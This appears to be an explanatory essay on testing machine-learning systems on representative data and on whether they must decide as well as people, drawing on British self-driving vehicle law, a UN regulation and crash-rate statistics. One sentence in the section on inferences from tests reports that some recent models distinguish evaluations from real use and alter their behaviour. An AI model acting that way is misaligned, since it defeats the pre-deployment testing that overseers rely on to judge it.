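# Testing machine-learning systems on representative data before deployment, and the requirement that they decide as well as people

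## What a test before deployment measures

A learned decision system makes decisions or recommendations using a model fitted to data, rather than hand-written rules. Such systems read medical scans, forecast the weather and recognise stop signs. Reading the code cannot show how well they decide, because their behaviour comes from data, so developers usually test them before release on cases like those the systems will handle in use. Often, a system must also decide at least as well as the people it replaces or advises.

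### How a model comes by its behaviour

To train a program to judge whether a radiology image shows cancer, a developer collects images with known answers and chooses a model, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure runs the formula on the images, compares its outputs with the known answers and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After many rounds, the formula reproduces most of the known answers, without anyone having written down what a tumour looks like.

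The code that runs the finished model is mostly arithmetic, and it can be free of mistakes even if the model's parameters detect tumours badly. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, contrasts this with a function that returns the date following a given date. A written specification defines the correct output for every input to that function, so one wrong date is a bug. Nobody can write such a specification for tumours, which is why the developer used machine learning. A single wrong prediction is therefore no reason to reject the model, and the decision depends on how often it errs and on which cases.

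*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of automotive software which found that about 40% of established software safety methods do not apply to machine-learning models. The paper also describes techniques for looking inside a network, one of which showed that a network trained to steer a car had learned to detect lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. At the time, however, designers used such techniques mainly to improve their networks rather than to assess safety, and complete formal verification was infeasible for images and video, so engineers had to assess a model by running it on cases and counting its errors.

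### Training, validation and test data

The test cases cannot be ones the model was trained on. A model with enough parameters can memorise its training examples and still fail on new cases, a fault known as overfitting. So developers split their data into three parts. They use the training data to set the model's parameters, and the validation data to compare candidate models and choose settings such as how complex the model may be. They keep the test data, or test set, out of both steps, ideally using it only once, for the final measurement.

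If a developer tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best validation score, that score probably overstates the model's performance, because part of it is due to luck on those particular cases. The same thing happens with a test set, only more slowly, if the developer sees a poor result, improves the model and tests it again on the same cases.

Small mistakes in when or how the data are split can greatly inflate a test score. Kästner reproduces a demonstration with 200 cases, each consisting of 10,000 random numbers and a random yes-or-no label. No model can do better than about 50% on new cases. The demonstration picked the 25 columns of numbers that best matched the labels across all 200 cases before splitting the data, and the resulting model scored 76% on its test set. If scans from one patient land in both the training and the test data, the model may recognise the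 patient and not the disease, so all of a patient's scans belong on the same side of the split. Where the task is to predict the future, the test data should come from a later period than the training data.

### What the score estimates

Write f for the model, (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the i-th of n test cases with its correct answer, and ℓ for a scoring rule, in the simplest case 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The test yields the empirical error,

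R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

which is the share of test cases the model got wrong. The quantity of interest is the expected error,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

the average over the whole population of cases from which the test set came. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions for reading the one as the other. The test data must be independent of the model, they must be statistically independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them.

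The middle condition usually takes the form that training cases, test cases and cases in use all come independently from the same distribution, which textbooks call the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption. The textbook chapter *Generalization* says that this assumption is strong, but that some assumption of its kind is needed to get started. Randomly splitting one set of independent cases makes the training and test data alike by construction, but no split can make that set resemble what the system will meet after release. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that nobody can test the i.i.d. assumption directly.

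The deployment population is all the cases the system will handle in use, in the proportions in which they will occur. A test set is representative if it allows an unbiased estimate of performance on that population, either directly or after a known reweighting. The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions (places, users, equipment, weather) in which a system is meant to work. A cancer model's domain might be adult patients and two makes of scanner. Its deployment population would also depend on how many of those patients are elderly and how often each scanner is used. If the model is moved to another hospital, the domain may stay the same while the population changes. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the model's training or test data and the data it receives in use. Kästner remarks that large language models train on so much text that it is difficult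 to imagine what would count as outside their training distribution.

### The basic measures, on 1,000 cases

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people come to be screened for a disease, and 50 of them have it. Two systems each estimate every person's probability of having the disease and flag anyone whose probability is above a threshold.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people flagged (true positives) | 45 | 20 |
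| Sick people missed (false negatives) | 5 | 30 |
| Healthy people flagged (false positives) | 55 | 30 |
| Healthy people cleared (true negatives) | 895 | 920 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 40% |
| Specificity | 94.2% | 96.8% |
| Average probability given to those flagged | 35% | 40% |
| Share of those flagged who are sick | 45% | 40% |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Both systems make 60 errors, so both reach 94%. Sensitivity, often called recall in machine-learning papers, is the share of sick people the system flags, which is 45 of 50 for A and 20 of 50 for B. Specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. A program that answered "healthy" for everybody would make 50 errors, so it would have a higher accuracy than either system, 95%, while finding no cases. This problem gets worse as the disease gets rarer. In Kästner's example, where one in 2,000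 people screened has cancer, the same program would be right 99.9% of the time.

How much better A is than B depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) show in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a threshold for action implies a ratio between the two. A surgeon who operates whenever the probability of malignancy is at least 10% accepts up to nine needless operations for each necessary one, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed cancer counts as 9 and a false alarm as 1, the errors of system A total 5 × 9 + 55 = 100, those of system B total 30 × 9 + 30 = 300, and those of the program that clears everybody total 450. If a false alarm were the worse error, B would be better than A. The ratio is a medical and ethical judgement on which clinicians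 differ. For the ovarian tumours discussed in the paper, clinicians in several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%.

A system is well calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 30% probability of being sick, about 30% are sick, and likewise at other values. Calibration matters whenever someone acts on the probability and not just on the flag. The last two rows of the table give a crude check. System B gave the people it flagged an average probability of 40%, and 40% of them were sick. System A gave the people it flagged an average of 35%, but 45% of them were sick, so its probabilities are too low in that group, even though it distinguishes sick people from healthy ones far better than B does.

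Van Calster and colleagues evaluate ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on data from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones, for a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 64% and an accuracy of 79%. Overall, 23% more tumours were malignant than the model's probabilities implied. Correcting the probabilities improved calibration and sensitivity but lowered accuracy, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would have rejected the correction.

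All of these measures are limited because they average over cases. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, give the example of a stop-sign detector, where the usual test does not account for whether a pedestrian or cyclist is also in the picture. They argue that a system's 99% accuracy may hide severe faults in the remaining 1%.

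### Correct answers, human baselines and parity

Every entry in the table depends on knowing who is sick. The reference standard is the answer that counts as correct when a decision is scored, such as a biopsy result or the verdict of a panel of experts. It can be wrong or disputed. According to a report by DST Group, Australia's defence research body, definitions of diseases keep changing as some are split and others merged, and where the true answer is contentious, accuracy on a test set is not a meaningful objective sign of correctness. For systems that write text, there is often no single right answer. Kästner lists the substitutes in use, including similarity to a reference text and ratings by human judges.

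A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the task set for the machine. Parity means performance at least equal to a stated human baseline on a stated measure. A claim that a system is "as good as physicians" can't be checked until it specifies both, and the result can depend on which measure is used. Suppose that physicians assess the same 1,000 people, find 40 of the 50 sick ones and raise 30 false alarms. Their accuracy is 96%, and system A falls short of them on both accuracy and specificity. But system A has higher sensitivity, at 90% compared with their 80%. If each miss is counted as nine false alarms, its weighted error total is also lower, at 100 compared with their 120.

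### Deciding alone and advising a person

In the comparison so far, the machine's answer counts as the decision. That fits a system that decides alone, whose errors take effect unless something else in the design catches them. But many systems only advise. In Kästner's cancer example, the system supports physicians, who confirm the final diagnosis.

For an advisory system, the figures in the table describe the advice. The person and the system make the decision together, and its quality depends on when the person follows the advice. Suppose the physicians review only the 100 people whom system A flags. They dismiss 40 of the 55 false alarms, but also 5 of the 45 true ones. Together, the physicians and the system find 40 sick people and raise 15 false alarms. Accuracy rises from the system's 94% to 97.5%, while sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%. If a missed case counts nine times as much as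 a false alarm, the weighted error total is 105, which is better than the physicians alone (120) and slightly worse than the system alone (100). These joint results can't be calculated from the separate scores of the system and the physicians.

People may also trust a system's advice without enough scrutiny, a problem called automation bias. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, includes this concern. A test of an advisory system therefore has to compare people working with it against people working without it.

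### Two inferences

Anyone who releases a system on the basis of such tests infers that if it erred on 6% of the test cases, it will err on about 6% of the cases it meets in use. The statistics above support this inference only for the population from which the test cases came. Rostamzadeh and colleagues say that held-out testing guarantees nothing about a model's behaviour in deployment. CADE's summary of the 2026 safety report makes the weaker claim that evaluations before deployment do not always predict behaviour in the real world. Some recent models also pose a problem that a tumour classifier does not. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that they can distinguish an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly.

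The other inference, from "as good as people" to "fit to deploy", could fail even if the system performed exactly as well in use as it did in the test. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports the criticism that test scores mislead about what models can do, especially when they compare machines with humans. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that a score supports a decision to deploy only if the measure reflects how much errors harm the people who act on the output and the test task matches the requirements of the application. In their example, the baseline is a physics-based weather forecasting system rather than people. GraphCast, a neural network, was the first machine-learning model to beat the established system on several key measures of a standard benchmark. But it tends to produce blurred forecasts at longer horizons, and the benchmark's default measures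 often penalise errors on storms too lightly, so an office that issues storm warnings could not tell from the ranking whether to switch.

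## Why human decision quality is taken as the bar, and the objections

Deciding whether to release a system with a 6% error rate requires choosing what to compare it with. The usual choice is the performance of the people who make the decision now. The several arguments for that choice do not all lead to the same bar.

### Three arguments for parity

The simplest argument for requiring a machine to do no more harm than a person is that the machine would replace a person who already makes the decision. If the machine does more harm on the same cases, the replacement adds harm, and saving money is rarely a good enough reason for that.

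This argument depends on there being a person to replace, and on the number of decisions staying the same. Let h be the average harm per decision when people decide, and m the average harm when the machine decides. If the machine takes over n decisions and also leads to a further a decisions that nobody would otherwise have made, total harm changes by

n(m − h) + a·m.

Parity makes the first term zero or negative but does not affect the second. Cheap driverless taxis might be as safe as taxi drivers and still add to road deaths, because people would make more journeys by car. The extra journeys may well be worth the risk, but parity does not show whether they are. Because h describes the people the machine would replace, including tired and drunk people, the argument supports a bar at actual human performance and no higher.

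A different argument starts from the person affected by the decision. Anyone who drives past a pedestrian owes them a certain standard of care. The pedestrian has not agreed to a lower standard and usually has no say in whether a person or a machine is driving, so the same standard should apply in both cases. The UK government (2022) reasoned this way when it proposed a safety standard for self-driving vehicles: the law expects human drivers to be competent and careful, so it should expect an equivalent level of safety from the vehicles. This sets a higher bar than the substitution argument does, because it is based on how people ought to drive rather than how they drive on average. The average includes drunk drivers, who are in breach of their duty. Goodall (2021) remarks in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* that a vehicle as safe as the average driver is, statistically,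 "somewhere between drunk and sober".

The remaining argument is about public acceptance. If people think machines decide worse than humans, they will refuse them and lose the benefit of the good ones. This is a prediction about behaviour, so evidence can support or undermine it. It is a weak moral premise, though, because the public might accept a dangerous machine or reject a safe one.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has applied the substitution argument to weapons. He holds that a machine that can use force should follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. Those laws require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. He thinks soldiers break these laws partly out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, which a robot need not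 have. A robot can also risk being shot while it waits to identify a target. Arkin claims only that such a machine could do better than people under fire, not that it would be perfect.

Critics answer that telling a civilian from a fighter often means judging what someone intends, as when a wounded soldier tries to surrender, and a robot's calmness helps little with that. Also, if robots spare an army its own casualties, its government may use force more often, and civilian deaths could rise even if each attack is as lawful as a soldier's would have been.

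### The careful and competent driver in British law

Great Britain has put a human standard for self-driving vehicles into an Act of Parliament. The groundwork came from the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend reforms of the law. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, lists the three candidate standards that they considered:

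- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- overall, safer than the average human driver

The first standard on the list is the duty of care, and the last is close to the substitution argument. The middle one is much stricter if read literally, because even careful drivers occasionally cause a crash. Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The Commissions therefore recommended that the law require the transport minister to publish a standard.

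In 2022 the UK government proposed holding self-driving vehicles to the standard of a "competent and careful" human driver. Of the respondents, 56% were in favour and 39% against. Some wanted a more ambitious standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one. The government's *Self-driving vehicle safety ambition consultation* kept the proposal and pointed to clause 2 of the Bill then before Parliament.

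That Bill became the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" if it can travel autonomously, safely (to an acceptably safe standard) and legally (with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction). The minister judges safety and legality for stated locations and circumstances, which amount to an operational design domain. In judging safety, the minister must have particular regard to a published statement of safety principles. Its drafters must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads in Great Britain are safer with the vehicles than without them.

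Automated vehicles that crashed 10% less often than the average driver would probably make the roads safer, even if they fell short of careful drivers. Travel could still become more dangerous if vehicles that matched careful drivers drew passengers away from buses. In the American figures that Goodall compiled for 2008 to 2017, 0.28 car occupants died per 100 million person-miles, compared with 0.015 bus occupants. A car a third safer than today's would still have about twelve times the death rate of a bus.

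The Department for Transport's draft principles, published on 17 June 2026, set the bar at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher standard. The department says that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that a stricter British rule would add to what manufacturers must do under international rules. It also expects a higher bar to delay the vehicles and their safety benefits, but doesn't estimate by how long.

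The ten principles mostly describe how a self-driving vehicle should behave. It should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, keep control, anticipate hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions, behave predictably and stay within the limits of its design. Under one principle, anyone who compares a vehicle with human drivers should use data from comparable places and circumstances, and the drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. The department's standard for these drivers resembles the one for test sets, which have to match the cases a system will meet.

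Some people suggested a numerical standard instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or a level of safety similar to that of a top percentage of drivers. The department decided against this because trials and pilots in Britain are too small to yield statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Risk also varies between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Finally, collision figures are available only after the vehicles are in use, but the minister has to decide whether to authorise them before then.

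The draft therefore assumes, and the department states as its own view, that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, self-driving vehicles together will be as safe as those drivers. This seems plausible for faults that human drivers have, but less so for faults that only machines have. The department itself warns that vehicles whose abilities differ from ours may introduce different risks. For example, an examiner who checks for good mirror use and smooth braking may not discover that a vehicle fails to recognise one kind of trailer.

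The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. No final statement had appeared by October. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the technology trade association techUK, explains that the department still has to analyse the responses and that Parliament must then approve the result. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses have approved a statement. techUK supports the chosen standard and the decision to avoid numerical targets, but asks for more guidance on how officials will apply the principles. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne report their firm's objection that some of the wording is weaker than the standard it is meant to express. For example, the draft says vehicles should be "considerate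 around" pedestrians and other people at risk, which is less than being at least as safe as a careful driver.

### The human-driver clause in the United Nations regulation

The draft of UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, has a similar clause. It requires, "as a general concept", that the system be no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver". The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on vehicle rules, voted for the text on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* described the vote as an adoption and said the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month.

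In a formal notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) still described the regulation as a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries party to the underlying agreement object within six months, so the earliest it could be adopted is around the end of January 2027.

The clause leaves a lot open. According to the meeting reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), the draft relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks. Shortly before the vote, the UK government's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposed explanatory text saying that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the human standard. They might use a model of a reference driver or a list of behaviours, so two manufacturers could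 satisfy the same clause while holding their systems to different human standards.

### Which human?

One of the main objections to parity is that this openness leaves the bar ill-defined. Before drafting its principles, the Department for Transport held a call for evidence, which drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. It summarises the responses in a second paper, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026). Some respondents argued that comparison with human drivers, especially average ones, could entrench an unambitious or poorly defined standard.

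Goodall shows how much depends on the choice of driver. He used an American study that recorded more than 3,500 drivers in their own cars over three years and 30 million miles. Because the recordings also covered ordinary driving without crashes, it was possible to estimate how common each kind of behaviour was and how much it added to the risk. Goodall's "model driver" is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Model driving made up about 18.7% of ordinary driving but only 12.3% of the 905 crashes. The crash rate for all driving was therefore

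1 ÷ (0.123 / 0.187) ≈ 1.5

times the rate for model driving. All drivers together had 20.2 crashes per million miles, so model driving comes out at about 13.5, a third lower. The same method gives a rate for each quality separately.

| Kind of driving | Crashes per 100 million miles | Compared with all driving |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 2,020 | |
| Sober | 2,010 | 0.5% lower |
| Rested | 2,007 | 0.6% lower |
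| Cautious | 1,479 | 27% lower |
| Attentive | 1,350 | 33% lower |
| Model driving | 1,347 | 33% lower |
| With a child in the rear seat | 673 | 67% lower |

Nearly all of the model driver's advantage comes from paying attention. Removing drunk driving hardly changes the crash rate, which is surprising given its prominence in this debate. This is probably because the figures include slow bumps that did no damage, many of them caused by distraction. Alcohol probably matters more in fatal crashes, so I would not apply the one-third figure to deaths, although Goodall does so in a list of possible benchmarks.

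In the last row, people with a child in the back crashed half as often as the model driver, which makes it harder to treat the careful driver as a fixed standard. They may have taken more care, or they may have driven on easier roads at safer times of day. Goodall's figures cannot separate these explanations.

A bar set at the level of the best drivers is hard to measure. In the same study, 3,546 drivers had 1,148 crashes, so a large share of them had none. Goodall points out that a vehicle held to the 99th percentile of drivers might never be permitted to crash.

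The vagueness is a reason for regulators to pick a definition, which they can do. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering how to assess automated lane keeping, defines a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That definition is clear and testable, but meeting it does not establish a driver's crash rate. Some respondents to the British call for evidence preferred to avoid the problem. They wanted officials to check before release that a manufacturer had followed good design, testing and safety engineering practice, and to compare the vehicles with human drivers once there was enough data from use.

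Courts can apply the careful and competent standard to human drivers without consulting crash rates because they judge one piece of driving after it has happened. A regulator has to judge how a vehicle will drive on millions of future journeys, which is hard to do without some idea of how often it will drive badly.

### Is parity too low?

Another objection accepts the comparison with humans but holds that deciding as well as people is not enough, because copies of one model share their faults, so their errors are not spread out as human errors are. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* gives an example. In June 2026 the American taxi company Waymo recalled 3,900 cars over a software problem that could lead them into closed construction zones on motorways. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction zone, and California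 then banned the company's vehicles from its motorways.

The effect is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose that each of N vehicles has a probability p of making a certain error in a given month, and that ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two vehicles. The expected number of errors is Np whatever the correlation, but the variance is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If each of 1,000 vehicles has a 1% chance of making an error in a given month, the expected number of errors is 10. If the vehicles err independently, as separate human drivers more or less do, the standard deviation is about 3, and a month with 30 errors would be extraordinary. If the correlation between the vehicles' errors is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32, so most months would have few errors and an occasional month would have very many.

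A test that compares averages will not show this difference, which can matter a great deal. Hospitals can cope with ten extra patients a month more easily than with a hundred in one day. An attacker who finds one fault can use it against every copy of the system. If a diagnostic model cannot recognise a patient's illness, going to another clinic that runs the same model will not help, whereas a second doctor might have seen what the first one missed.

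The reply is that a shared fault is also easier to find and repair. If one driverless taxi enters a closed road, engineers can change the software in the whole fleet, while nobody can correct a bad habit in every human driver at once. A fleet can also have a serious shared fault and still crash less than human drivers overall. Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, even with its trouble at construction zones. I think the objection shows that an average is not enough, but not that the required average should be higher. It supports a limit on how many vehicles can fail together and a quick way to stop them.

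A related objection is that a machine cannot be held accountable. A driver who injures somebody has to explain the crash, may face prosecution and can lose their licence. The Automated Vehicles Act addresses this by requiring every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company. The entity must be of good repute and financial standing, and is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test. If one of its vehicles commits a traffic infraction or stops meeting the test, the minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the entity's consent. The minister can also suspend it on suspicion, during an inquiry. An authorisation may cover every vehicle of a type, so a suspension can apply to all the vehicles that share a fault.

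Compensation is handled separately, under a 2018 Act. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), by the London law firm Anthony Gold, explains that the insurer pays for injuries that an insured automated vehicle causes while driving itself, and the injured person need not prove negligence. The firm doubts that this covers the robotaxis now in London, because a safety driver supervises each one. The part of the 2024 Act that creates the responsible entity was also not yet in force in June 2026, so most of the law that answers this complaint has yet to take effect. Even when it does, it will not satisfy people who think the blame for a death should fall on somebody who could have chosen otherwise at the time.

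Another objection is that human drivers are a poor model to copy. Several respondents to the call for evidence said that the public expects much more of systems than of individuals, and pointed to railways and airlines. In Goodall's figures, cars had 0.28 occupant deaths per 100 million person-miles, compared with 0.034 for passenger rail and 0.001 for commercial air travel. However, trains run on their own tracks, and airliners do not have to avoid cyclists or other road traffic. Goodall considers buses the closest comparison because they share the road with other traffic and have trained drivers and regular inspections.

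Buses, however, were involved in 1.6 deaths of people outside the vehicle per 100 million vehicle-miles, twice the rate for cars, perhaps because they drive in crowded city streets. A bar that counted only passengers would leave out these deaths. Goodall gives the example of an automated vehicle that saves 1,000 car occupants and kills 100 more pedestrians. Parity on average would not rule this vehicle out, since it saves 900 lives on balance, but many people would still object because the pedestrians bear a new risk for the sake of the passengers. The British draft is meant to prevent such a trade with a provision that vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

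### Is parity too high?

The substitution argument does not apply where there is no one to replace. In the earlier screening example, system B had a weighted error total of 300, compared with 120 for the physicians, so it falls far short of parity. But a clinic without a physician finds none of the sick people, which gives a total of 450, so system B would be an improvement there. Requiring it to match physicians would keep it out of that clinic and leave the patients worse off.

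This holds only if somebody can act on the result. A flag is of no use to a patient who cannot get a biopsy. A health ministry that has installed a cheap, mediocre system may also feel less pressure to train doctors later. The right comparison is with what would happen over the following years without the system, and people who disagree about parity in poor regions often disagree about what that would be.

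The argument about delay is similar. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research organisation RAND compared allowing automated vehicles onto American roads once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled these policies under different assumptions about how quickly the vehicles would improve and how quickly people would adopt them. The earlier introduction saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the assumptions and in the long term under all of them, in some cases hundreds of thousands more.

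A stripped-down version of the calculation shows why the result is so one-sided. If a country has D road deaths a year, and automated vehicles that are safer by a proportion g do a share s of the driving, they save roughly

D × s × g

lives a year. The product is positive whenever the vehicles are safer than the drivers they replace. So early release is better in every year, provided that it does not reduce s or g later on.

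The conclusion depends mostly on that proviso. In a country with 1,000 road deaths a year, vehicles that are 10% safer and do 20% of the driving would save 20 lives a year, or 200 over ten years. But their crashes might cause a scandal that delays a later generation of vehicles by one year. If that generation would have been 75% safer and done half the driving, the delay would lead to 375 more deaths, which exceeds the number of lives saved by the early release. These numbers are invented, but they show that a fairly modest public backlash could reverse the conclusion. However, if manufacturers learn from vehicles in use, early release would raise g and strengthen the case for it.

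The argument also brings the reasons for parity into conflict. A vehicle that crashes 20% less often than the average driver passes on substitution, since replacing average drivers with it would prevent crashes, but it fails on duty of care if Goodall is right that a model driver crashes 33% less. Someone who cares only about how many people are hurt will want the vehicle on the road, while someone who starts from the duty of care will answer that a pedestrian it hits, whom a careful driver would have missed, still has a complaint even if the vehicle saves lives elsewhere. I find it hard to see how data could settle this, because the two sides can agree on every crash rate and still disagree about whether the vehicle should be on the road.

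The British standard holds self-driving vehicles to the duty of a careful driver, and there is a practical reason not to demand more. In the call for evidence, some respondents wanted a higher bar, and others warned that it would slow deployment. One respondent thought that overly cautious vehicles might provoke human drivers into driving more aggressively.

### What people say they would accept

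Whether a backlash is likely depends on what the public will tolerate, which researchers have mostly studied through surveys. Goodall reviews a survey by Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) of 499 residents of Tianjin, China. Each person judged acceptable death rates for either self-driving or human-driven vehicles, so nobody compared the two directly. Half of those asked about human drivers accepted a rate of 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles. The corresponding rate for self-driving vehicles was 0.028, 86% lower. The researchers concluded that self-driving vehicles would be tolerable if they were 75–80% safer than human drivers, and broadly acceptable if they were about 99% safer.

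However, the respondents' instructions put the American death rate at about a quarter of its true value, as Goodall found when he converted the units. Half of the respondents wanted self-driving vehicles to be at least 90% safer relative to the rate they had been told. Relative to the actual rate, the same answer means about 98% safer, which would allow one-fiftieth of today's deaths rather than one-tenth. The error makes the exact threshold unreliable, but the finding that people ask more of machines than of human drivers still holds, because both groups read the same figures.

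Death rates this small are hard to picture, so Nees (2019, also described by Goodall) asked 504 people recruited online to think in percentiles. They ranked their own driving and then stated how safe a self-driving vehicle should be before it was allowed on public streets. Among the participants, 81% considered themselves safer than the median driver, although at most half of any group of drivers can be safer than its median. The median participant wanted a vehicle 8.7 percentile points safer than their own self-rating, and 66% wanted one safer than themselves.

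Such an answer is ambiguous. In Goodall's example, a driver at the 40th percentile believes that she is at the 70th and asks for a vehicle at the 90th. The survey does not show whether she wants a vehicle that is really at the 90th percentile or just one that is 20 points better than she is, which would put it at the 60th.

In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan attributed the high demands to two known biases. People distrust algorithms even when the algorithms perform well, and most people think they drive better than average. Someone who believes that she drives unusually well, and that the vehicle is only better than average, has no reason to use it. The paper reported three preregistered studies, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance, and 4,566 participants in total. The biases proved hard to overcome, which suggests that a regulator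 cannot count on an information campaign to lower the public's bar to parity.

British evidence is less clear-cut. In *Safety first?*, a survey report cited by the Department for Transport, the consultancy DG Cities found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, but that raising the standard above that of careful and competent drivers could significantly increase support. Messages about the vehicles' safety features also worked better than messages about human error. These findings count somewhat against the department's choice of standard, at least for public acceptance.

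The department also commissioned six workshops in three places, a format that gives people time to learn about a subject and discuss trade-offs before they form a view (Department for Transport, *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles*, 2026). Participants gave moderate support to the careful and competent standard, and more once they understood that it is higher than the average driver's. They often found the phrase ambiguous. They explained it by describing how a good driver behaves, seldom mentioning crash statistics, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving exam as the benchmark. Six workshops cannot show how common a view is in Britain, but they are better evidence of how people reason. Here they suggest that some of the resistance to a "human" standard comes from people picturing an average driver instead of a careful and competent one.

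Surveys like these can show that people judge machines more strictly than they judge each other, and that the wording of a question changes the answer. They are poor evidence for a particular number, because respondents lose nothing by demanding 99%, and few are likely to have weighed it against the years of ordinary crashes that might pass while engineers work towards it. People may act quite differently when a cheap driverless taxi is waiting outside, so Goodall suggests studying actual choices. But these choices only show what passengers will accept, and pedestrians who cross in front of the taxi have not made any such choice.

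Safety may not be the main obstacle to acceptance. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports a YouGov poll in eight countries, in which 73% of Britons said they would feel uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car. Their greatest concern was the effect on jobs, which more than 60% expected to be negative, and a car that drove as well as the most careful person would not address that concern.

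## How a representative test set is built

A test score describes a system's performance on the population the test cases came from, so building a test set starts with choosing that population. Developers usually state the intended use, describe the deployment population, find a source of cases, draw a sample, obtain the correct answers, check that the cases are independent of the training data, and then lock and document the set. Early mistakes are the hardest to repair. If a developer samples cases from the wrong hospital, for example, better labels will not make the test set representative.

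### Intended use and the deployment population

The intended use determines which cases belong in the test and which errors matter. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a camera component that detects stop signs so that a car will stop at junctions. The component's stated scope is "public streets in Germany". The dangerous error is to report confidently that there is no sign when there is one, so the safety test needs a sample of images from German streets with a stop sign in them. Images without a sign cannot reveal this error, although the manufacturer would need them to measure how often the car brakes when there is no sign.

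Cars do not always stay within the scope. A driver may cross into France, or Germany may redesign the sign. Since nobody can sample "everywhere else" representatively, Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, which is that the component always fails there. If p is the failure rate within the scope and q is the share of uses outside it, the overall failure rate is at most

p(1 − q) + q.

If the overall failure rate must not exceed 0.2%, and the 0.05% of uses that fall outside the scope are all counted as failures, the failure rate within the scope can be no higher than about 0.15%. A narrow scope is easier to sample, but uses outside it count towards the permitted error. The test cannot measure q, the share of uses outside the scope, so q has to be estimated from records of past use and expert judgement.

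The description of the population must also include proportions. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that no one can show that a sample represents a population without knowing how that population is distributed. Developers usually rely on last year's patient records, a census or traffic counts, so the claim that a sample is representative can be no more reliable than those figures.

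### The sampling frame

The sampling frame is the list or source from which the developer draws cases, such as last year's records at three clinics. It nearly always differs from the deployment population. Last year's records leave out people who missed their appointments, scans deleted as unreadable, and next year's patients, who will be scanned on a new machine.

*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) uses the term "selective forces" for influences that can bias a sample, such as people not answering surveys or production processes drifting over time. A developer who has observed a selective force can often correct for it through the sampling design or by weighting the data afterwards. An unnoticed force biases the result, and the data may not show any sign of it. The paper also cites a proposal by Kelly and colleagues (2019) that each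 healthcare provider should assemble its own test set from its own patients. This brings the sampling frame closer to the population, though a small hospital may not have enough cases.

### What "representative" can mean

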